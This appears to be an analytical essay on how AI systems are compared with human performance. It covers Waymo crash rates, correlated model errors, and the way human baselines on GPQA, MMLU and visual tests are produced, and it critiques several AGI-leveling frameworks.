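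The benchmark covers every human driver in the area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer, but it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in collision-avoidance studies, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Taxi drivers would be the natural choice under the specialist-in-each-job standard, but Waymo says no suitable public data on them exist.

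The objections limit where the result applies, but there is still a strong case that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they use. The AGI Society includes these crash rates among the benchmarks relevant to claims about AGI, although they measure performance rather than generality.

### Why equal error rates can have different consequences

Waymo's record supports the reply that "humans err too", because it would be odd to reject a driver for some crashes when it has far fewer than the people it replaces. But two workers with the same error rate may not be equally safe to employ, because it also matters whether their errors happen together and whether anyone can spot and fix them.

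Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently of one another, but Waymo cars all run much the same software, so one weakness can affect all of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road and the company suspended its service, but a day like this would barely change a crash rate averaged over a year.

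Mistakes are easier to correct in Waymo's cars than in human drivers, because one update can fix a fault across the whole fleet, whereas thousands of drivers would each have to learn the same lesson. But a person can often learn from a mistake the same day, while a machine may repeat it until its developer corrects it.

Independent errors are also easier to reduce by asking more people. In a conversation excerpted in Conversable Economist (2019), Kahneman says that taking 12 underwriters' assessments of the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave only the bias they share. Averaging 12 independent judgments actually reduces the random error by about 70%, but it doesn't reduce the shared error. So 12 copies of one AI model are much less useful than 12 underwriters if the copies all make the same mistake.

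### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google test published in November 2026, gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions consist of four versions of each of 136 tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

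Kelly and colleagues then made the test harder by requiring a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. They ran every question six times to estimate how often this would happen. The five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

If the same models had made their errors at random, they would have averaged only about 60%, because even a 3% error rate adds up over 16 attempts. They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions. It almost always failed the same questions, so asking again rarely helped.

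Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same version of a task. In one task family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11. A model from one company may therefore be a poor check on a model from another.

It is hard to tell from an answer whether it is wrong. When they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. Even at the highest rate, such hedging isn't necessarily a useful warning, because Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right.

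To make the test hard for models, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three of four people had answered correctly. The failure rates therefore don't represent everyday use. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and image reading was the category in which people did best.

People correctly answered 90.8% of the final questions they saw on one try, which is below the top models' scores, but they saw only one version of each task and nobody tested them again. If their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. If each person always succeeded or always failed on a given family of tasks, the figure would stay near 91%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the range is too wide to say whether people are more consistent than the models.

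*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers a little evidence on this from an experiment in which 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions and later retried the ones they had got wrong. Their two answers were moderately consistent, so human errors are not purely random. The experiment did not repeat the questions they had got right, so it could not measure how often people make mistakes on things they can do.

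### Whether small errors add up

Most jobs involve many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If a worker has a 1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Catching and fixing errors along the way changes this a great deal:

| Errors caught and fixed | Errors left per step | 100-step tasks free of error |
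|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |

Yann LeCun used the first line of this reasoning in 2023 to argue that language models were a dead end. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. This probability shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

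The formula is correct if *e* is constant, the errors are independent and a model can never recover from an error. Under the same assumptions, a person following a procedure with HEART's 0.3% chance of error per step would complete 100 steps correctly only 74% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 5% of the time. People manage long projects largely because they notice and correct their mistakes.

Models can also correct their own mistakes, at least with text. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at two settings, where it wrote an average of 29 and 6,616 tokens of reasoning before answering. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, its score for 16 correct answers in a row was 55.1% at the lower setting and 97.5% at the higher one. If every token carried a fixed risk of irreparable error, writing over 200 times as many should have made the model much worse. On visual tasks the score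 rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, perhaps because more reasoning cannot help once the model has misread an object.

LeCun's claim is therefore wrong as a general law about language models, but a weaker version is true, because errors that nobody catches still accumulate. Kelly and colleagues note earlier research in which models completed far fewer tasks as the tasks grew longer. How much this matters depends on the quality of the checking. In formal mathematics a program can reject every invalid step, so a model can produce a very long, correct proof. Bookkeepers have a partial equivalent, since the accounts must balance, but doctors usually have no such check.

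Human checking varies just as much. In a 1983 handbook for American nuclear plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that someone who checks routine work against written instructions misses one error in ten, which would give the 90% in the table. Second readers of mammograms do much worse. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in Denmark the first radiologist alone detected 63.7% of cancers, while two radiologists with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%. The second reading and that procedure together recovered a net 28% or so of the cancers that the first radiologist had missed. If checking caught only 28% of errors, a 1% error rate per step would leave about 49% of 100-step tasks free of error.

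A person who checks a machine may also start to repeat its mistakes. In the mammogram experiment where half of the women had cancer, radiologists with AI support found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found on their own. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training in using AI.

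## How human scores on AI tests are produced

Researchers call the human score on an AI test a human baseline, and claims that a machine is "superhuman" usually rest on one. The same model can be above or below the baseline depending on who took the test, under what conditions, and how the researchers combined the answers. For example, the human score on Humanity's First Exam might have been quite different if other people had taken the test, or if the same people had had less time.

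### Four human scores for the same pictures

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, first checked the papers that introduced 101 tests in which a model answers questions about a picture. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original researchers may have worked carefully, but readers cannot tell.

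They then ran their own experiment with 153 participants and 960 questions, 96 from each of ten tests. They cut each question down to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move one's eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after the picture. The 100 people who took this version online scored as follows:

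| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Picture for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then the picture for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| Picture for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| Question, then the picture for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

The scores differ by 14 points across the rows, although the questions were the same, and by 24 points on RealWorldQA, one of the ten tests. Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time to look at the picture but only 1.8 when they had a glimpse, presumably because a glimpse leaves no time to search it.

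Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen scored higher than people who saw the picture briefly and then read the question, but only six scored higher than people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the other seven of the thirteen outscored humans therefore depended on test conditions that papers almost never report.

The last row is the fairest of the four comparisons, and Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard, because models normally receive the question with the picture and have no 80-millisecond limit. They add that people could do better than this, since participants could not zoom in.

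Scores also depend on the number of answer options. A separate group of 33 people answered 192 of the questions with their original two to five options and scored 16 to 21 points lower than people who answered the two-option versions. The models scored 18 to 26 points lower. Comparing a model's score on one format with people's score on the other would therefore mean very little.

### The missing 38 points on V*

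V* tests the ability to see small details in large, high-resolution pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in the new experiment scored only 60.6% even when they read the question first and had unlimited time. In the other three conditions they scored between 47.8% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Whether a model that scored 80% did better than people would depend on whether it was compared with the published human score or the new one.

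Kang and colleagues call the comparison approximate. The published score covers the whole test with its original answer options, while theirs covers 96 questions with two options each. They also note that the test's creators wanted a human score only to show that the questions were solvable.

Screen size is a more likely cause of the gap than the change of format, because having fewer options should have made the questions easier. The largest pictures in the experiment were 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. On one V* question, at least three in five people answered wrongly in every condition, while 13 of the 14 models that read the picture and question together answered correctly. Letting participants zoom in would test this explanation, but nobody has done so yet.

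For another of the tests, Winoground, the published human score of 89.5% was within two points of the new one. Some published baselines can therefore be reproduced closely, but a reader can't tell from the score alone which ones are reliable.

### Whether models and people miss the same questions

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, while people scored 81.0% in the condition where they did best. The model missed 28 questions that most people in that condition got right. Every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most of those people missed.

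Among the 11 strongest models, 76% of the questions that people missed and models got right came from three tests, two of which depend on fine detail. The models' mistakes were more scattered. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 models.

A model and people will make some of the same errors by chance, especially if the model makes many. Kang and colleagues therefore estimated from each model's accuracy alone how often it would disagree with the majority of people, then compared that with how often it did. For example, they expected a model called SigLIP to disagree on about 430 questions with the people who had only a glimpse. It disagreed on about 370, so SigLIP and those people tended to miss the same questions.

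Six of the models, including SigLIP, process the picture without using the question. Five of these six made errors most like those of people who saw the picture briefly and read the question afterwards. Of the 14 models that process the picture and question together, 11 made errors most like those of people who had unlimited time. The evidence for these matches is mixed. The first group's pattern is about what one would expect from its low accuracy. The second group's pattern is partly independent of accuracy, but it weakened when Kang and colleagues compared models on questions chosen to equalise their accuracy.

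Agreement between models and people was also modest. The closest match between a model and a group of people was about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One person's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63 in the easiest condition. Kang and colleagues conclude only that models and people sometimes fail on the same questions, not that they see in the same way.

Asking models to imitate people did not work either, so researchers who want a human baseline still have to test humans. When Kang and colleagues told 12 models to answer as a person would under each condition, including after a glimpse, the models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points, compared with 14 for real people.

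### Specialists and outsiders on GPQA

Changing who takes a test can change the human score more than changing the conditions. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, then tried to answer questions written by other experts in their own field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these experts, who had PhDs or were studying for them, scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on a typical question.

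Laziness is unlikely to explain the outsiders' low score, since they could earn large bonuses for correct answers, according to an NYU blog post by one of the test's creators. A model that scored 50% would have done much better than a clever outsider with a search engine and much worse than a specialist.

No individual scored 65% on the whole of GPQA, because each expert answered questions only in their own field. A physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% in each of biology and chemistry would score about 44% overall if the three subjects had equal numbers of questions. GPQA's expert baseline is therefore an example of the specialist-in-each-job standard.

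People often quote a higher expert score of 74%, which counts some wrong answers as correct. The experts' answers differed from the official ones 35% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases the experts later explained how they had gone wrong. Counting those cases as correct gives 74%. The post sensibly uses this figure to estimate how many questions have an answer that experts agree on, but it is a poor measure of how well experts perform, because it gives them credit for questions they got wrong. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* wrongly describes the adjustment as removing flawed questions.

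Developers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question could enter it only if both experts who checked it had answered correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to have answered incorrectly. The original human scores of 65% and 34% don't apply to Diamond, because under these rules the experts who checked its questions would score close to 100%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis nonetheless gives those scores for Diamond on its page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

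A fair human baseline for *GPQA* Diamond requires people who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs in 2024 and later reported an expert baseline of 70%. The UK AI Security Institute lists 69.7% on its *GPQA* page, probably the same figure, but credits it to the original paper.

Model scores have changed far more than human ones. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%, the first model to beat the recruited experts. GPT-5.2 reached 92% in December 2025, and Artificial Analysis has since measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Current models clearly outperform specialists on this kind of question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test.

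OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1's result did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Much of the model's lead came from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry.

A model's score also depends on how the test is run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines to answer some scientific questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18% on Diamond when the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The first score is far above the 70% baseline and the second is well below it. The first also includes answers from Opus 4.8, so it isn't strictly Fable 5's.

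### Crowd workers and imagined experts on MMLU

The range of human scores is wider still on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that people without special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%, about what someone would get by knowing one answer in eight and guessing the rest.

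Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. Some of the questions came from practice material for real exams, so where possible the researchers used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam, which was about 87% for the American medical licensing exams. Where they had no such score, they made "an educated guess".

The resulting "expert" is an imaginary team with an outstanding candidate in every subject. An ordinary qualified doctor would probably score below the medical member of that team, and would do much worse on the law questions.

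In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, nine points above the crowd workers and 46 points below the estimated score for experts. Whether it did better than humans on the test therefore depended on which group it was compared with. Its best subject was American foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%, about what guessing would produce.

By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 92.3% on MMLU, above the expert estimate. The test is no longer very useful for comparing leading models, and Artificial Analysis has moved a harder version, MMLU-Pro, to its list of legacy tests.

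### Average, panel or best attempt

Researchers also have to turn many people's answers into one score. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%, but if the researchers take the majority answer to each question, the panel scores about 94%. A model that scored 90% would be above the average person but below the panel.

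Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that SuperGLUE, a popular collection of ten language tests, used both methods. Most of its human scores came from majority votes, but the score for a test of word meanings was an average of individual scores. The best systems of the time outscored humans on six of the ten tests.

Some of the choices behind SuperGLUE's baselines raised the human score, and others may have lowered it. For six of the tests, only workers who did at least as well as the median in training could take part, and the human score came from a vote among five of them on each answer. On another test, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which may not have encouraged much effort. People also answered only a sample of the questions, in one case 3% of those that the models had to answer.

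Developers can pool a model's answers too. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question, GPT-4o's score rose from 50.6% to 56.1%, while o1's rose only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Comparing a model's pooled answers with a person's single attempt would favour the model, though by less than a percentage point in o1's case.

A third option is to use the best human attempt as the human score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this in a test of how well AI systems plan experiments. The test has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as training a language model. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system writes the code, so programming skill has little effect on the result. Each person or model has up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip and 120 hours in total.

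Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

The main measure compares how much computing time a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If the expert used 20 hours of computing time and the model used 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

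The baseline is the best expert attempt at each task, which is harder to beat than an average expert's score. With 24 people and eight tasks, there were about three experts per task, and the best of three randomly chosen people will on average be better than 75% of their group. The best attempt may also have been partly lucky. The models' scores had no such advantage, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged them over six attempts per task. This makes Opus 5.5's lead more impressive.

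The lead is still only over the best of a few people, and a larger group of experts would probably have set a higher baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier depends on the experts' skill. They calculated its 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, by resampling the tasks and the attempts. This apparently leaves out the uncertainty about which experts they recruited.

Some test makers use other baselines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, records how long human experts take to finish a task, and ARC Prize tests panels of people on its puzzles.

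### What a claim to beat humans has to specify

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose rules for reporting test results, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. They wrote the rules for tests of whether an AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but say that many of them would also suit other subjects. For human baselines, they distinguish the minimum that developers should report from what would earn full credit:

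| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, including any likely bias |
| Results | An appropriate summary, such as the average | The statistical uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and tools such as web access | How the researchers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

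Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Testing people might be illegal or too expensive, for example, or earlier models might already have scored far above experts.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented study in which 15 biologists average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 65% would beat that average, but the study would be too small to show that the model was better than such experts in general. Many real baselines have no confidence interval, so readers cannot make this check.

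In a product announcement, a weak human baseline makes a model look more impressive than it is. In a safety test, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Their rules cover only reporting, so a developer could follow all of them and still test the wrong people, though full reporting would let readers notice.

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it said the model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. OpenAI specified the questions, the experts' level of education and the number of attempts the model had, but not how many experts took part, whether they answered only in their own fields, how long they had, whether they could search the web or how uncertain their score was. The claim was probably true of the people OpenAI tested, but without those details nobody could repeat the comparison with a different group of PhDs.

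## Placing machines on the range of human abilities

A single human score doesn't show how much people differ. An average of 65% could come from a group in which everybody scored close to 65%, or from one in which half scored 95% and half 35%. A machine that scored 75% would beat everyone in the first group but only half of the second. Several researchers therefore want to compare machines with a whole distribution of people and report, for example, that a machine does better than 70% of them. These researchers have made very different choices about which people and which abilities to include.

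### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate AI systems separately on generality and on how well they perform compared with people. Their examples date from September 2023:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
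| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a machine's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?* by arguing that employers don't fill most jobs with randomly selected people.

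The result is close to the specialist-in-each-job standard, with the machine having to match the median specialist. The surgeon in the four-job table could be Competent or better at surgery, but she is unskilled at wiring, bookkeeping and translation. If the list of tasks consisted of jobs like these, she would be at level 1 overall, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. She might well reach level 2 if the list consisted of things nearly all adults can do, such as following a conversation.

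Morris and colleagues require a machine to reach a given level on "most" tasks, but do not list the tasks. They expect "most" to mean a very high percentage, but probably not 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

It is also unclear who counts as skilled. Suppose 1,000 people can write some code and 100 of them are professionals. A model that writes better code than all 900 amateurs and ten of the professionals is at the 91st percentile of people who can code, which makes it an Expert, but it is only at the 10th percentile of professionals, well short of Competent. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw.

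Without a benchmark, the ratings are matters of judgment. Morris and colleagues thought that the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classified the models as "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they rated the models as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI of any level, which matches their rating for essays and coding but not their overall rating. According to Todd, the 2025 update of the framework still rated AI as only Emerging.

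The levels make some disagreements about AGI easier to see. Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition to the Competent level and the one in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso. One person could therefore use "AGI" to mean a machine as good as the median skilled adult, while another means one as good as the best in a hundred.

### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

*Levels of AGI* leaves the list of tasks open, whereas *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists built this theory over more than a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

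One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and these include smell, touch and the control of movement. *A Definition of AGI* omits physical abilities because its aim is to measure the mind, not the body's sensors and muscles. It has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points:

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
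|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind while changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
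| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hearing whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old, so the 57% is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the project's website still gave results only for these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published figures in November. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it act as an agent.

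The framework also offers little evidence of how people perform. Its definition refers to "a well-educated adult", but a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, which is a higher standard than a college degree. Burnell and colleagues cite this framework among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without scores from a sample of graduates, nobody knows whether a typical one would get 95% or 75%.

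An unaided graduate would probably lose some marks. Three of the ten points for visual processing are for generating images and short videos, and one example is a video of somebody typing. A person could film that scene but could not generate the video directly, as a model does. Burnell and colleagues list native image generation among the abilities that AI systems have and humans do not. So perhaps no human could score 100% on a test in which 100% is supposed to mean human-level.

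*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two graders can give the same model different totals.

Weighting the domains equally is another choice, and Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weights would be reasonable. The version of CHC theory with 16 broad abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging those two domains and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%. This change makes little difference to either model, but it would matter more for a model that was excellent at everything except memory.

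### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Google DeepMind's newer framework would measure people as well as machines. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

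Researchers first test the AI system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They want to sample widely, but they set these limits because they think real-world tasks involve abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and through schooling. They would use the same sample for every faculty, whereas Morris and colleagues would compare a machine with a different group for each skill.

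So far there are no results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical ones, and say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The two frameworks also differ on tools. *A Definition of AGI* treats web search and very long inputs as workarounds that can hide a weak memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that a history test then measures how well the system searches rather than what it remembers, and they let the designers of each test decide whether to allow tools. A model that looked everything up could therefore do well on memory in Burnell's framework and badly in *A Definition of AGI*.

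### How many people are above the median at everything

Burnell and colleagues say that a machine scoring above the sample's median on all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median on all ten.

If the ten faculties were independent, a person's chance of being above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Real abilities are correlated, as the evidence for a general factor shows. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to exactly 1 in 11.

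We can see why by modelling a person's score on each faculty as the sum of two numbers. One, *S*, is the same for all ten faculties, like a general ability. The other, *U*, is specific to each faculty. The single *S* and the ten *U*s are independent and come from the same bell curve centred on zero. *S* then accounts for half the variance in each score, so the correlation between any two faculties is 0.5.

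A person is above the median on a faculty when *S* + *U* is greater than zero, which means *U* is greater than −*S*. A person is above the median on all ten faculties when −*S* is smaller than all ten *U*s. The bell curve is symmetrical, so −*S* behaves like one more draw from it. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so −*S* is the smallest one time in eleven.

Other correlations give different shares, though none of those below comes close to half:

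| Correlation between each pair of faculties | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.7 | 17% |

Matching the median on every faculty is therefore more than most people do. Yet most people would still be better than a machine exactly at the median on at least one faculty. With correlations of 0.5 between the ten faculties, one person in 11 would beat the machine on all ten, one would lose to it on all ten, and the other nine would be better at some and worse at others.

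The same applies at the top of the scale. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. Under the same assumptions, about one person in 15 would still beat it on at least one. They add that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny.

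The typical-person standard could instead allow for how uneven people's abilities are. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, half of all people would be at or below about the 14th percentile on their weakest faculty. The machine would then have to score above the 14th percentile on every faculty and reach the median on average. Requiring the median on all ten faculties should not be called a standard of typical human ability, but it may still be sensible for a machine that has to work without help, since people can pass a task they are bad at to a colleague.

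### Levels based on the whole world

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, take everyone alive as the reference population. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly. If that share is *p*, the level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *B*, the base, is the number by which the share falls with each extra level. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people could answer is at level 1, one that 1% could answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer is at level 3.

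One of the questions comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Students must work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace and a formula linking pace length to steps per minute. Only 19% got it right. If 8% of the world's population could answer it correctly, the question would be at level 1.1.

The levels themselves come from an earlier project called ADeLe, which has written descriptions of levels 0 to 5 for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Its designers assumed a base of about 10 for all of them. Romero and colleagues tested this with questions from PISA and four other sources. A language model graded what each question demanded, and language models also estimated what share of the world would answer it correctly. For each ability, Romero and colleagues kept the questions on which that ability was the greatest demand, or tied for it. They averaged the estimated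 difficulty at each level and drew a straight line through the averages. The steeper the line, the larger the base:

| Ability | Base | Going up three levels divides the share who succeed by about |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a competent person) | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 5,100 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
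| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

If these figures are right, the original levels were far from comparable across abilities. Rising three levels in attention would have moved a model past a far larger share of humanity than rising three levels in comprehension. After adjusting the scales to make them comparable, Romero and colleagues find that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

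The individual bases are unreliable, however. Each line is fitted to five averages at most. For one ability, coping with unusual tasks, the line explains only 12% of the variation in those averages. For social cognition, the line slopes the wrong way, as if more people could answer the harder questions. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having few examples. They also excluded every question that needed a picture, so the low base for spatial reasoning may show only that text is a poor way to test it.

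### Asking language models how people would do

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the comparison depends on how well language models can estimate such a sample's results. Romero and colleagues tested the models' estimates using groups whose results they already had. They told five models how one group, such as the younger participants or those from one country, had done on a question, and asked the models to predict the success rate of everyone who answered it.

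The two most informative sources were ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests taken mostly by young adults, and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren. A simple alternative is to assume that everyone did exactly as well as the group. The errors are in percentage points, and the correlations show how well the predictions followed the real differences between questions:

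| Test | Average error, assuming no difference | Average error, five models | Correlation, assuming no difference | Correlation, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 6.8 | 3.0 to 4.3 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 | 12.1 to 16.4 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, the models cut the error roughly in half. On TIMSS, three of the five had larger errors than the simple assumption, the other two were barely better, and all five tracked differences between questions less well. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of averages do not cover exactly the same cases, but it suggests that the language models added little or nothing on TIMSS.

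Romero and colleagues argue that the TIMSS errors are systematic. They sorted countries by how well the models had done into two clusters, with average correlations of about 0.59 and about 0.02. The better cluster was mainly Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, while the worse one included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They conclude that the method degrades with "cultural distance".

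Sorting countries by performance would always produce a better group and a worse one, but the countries in each group do look meaningful. If Romero and colleagues are right about the cause, the difference in performance is a serious problem for a scale based on the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where the models do well.

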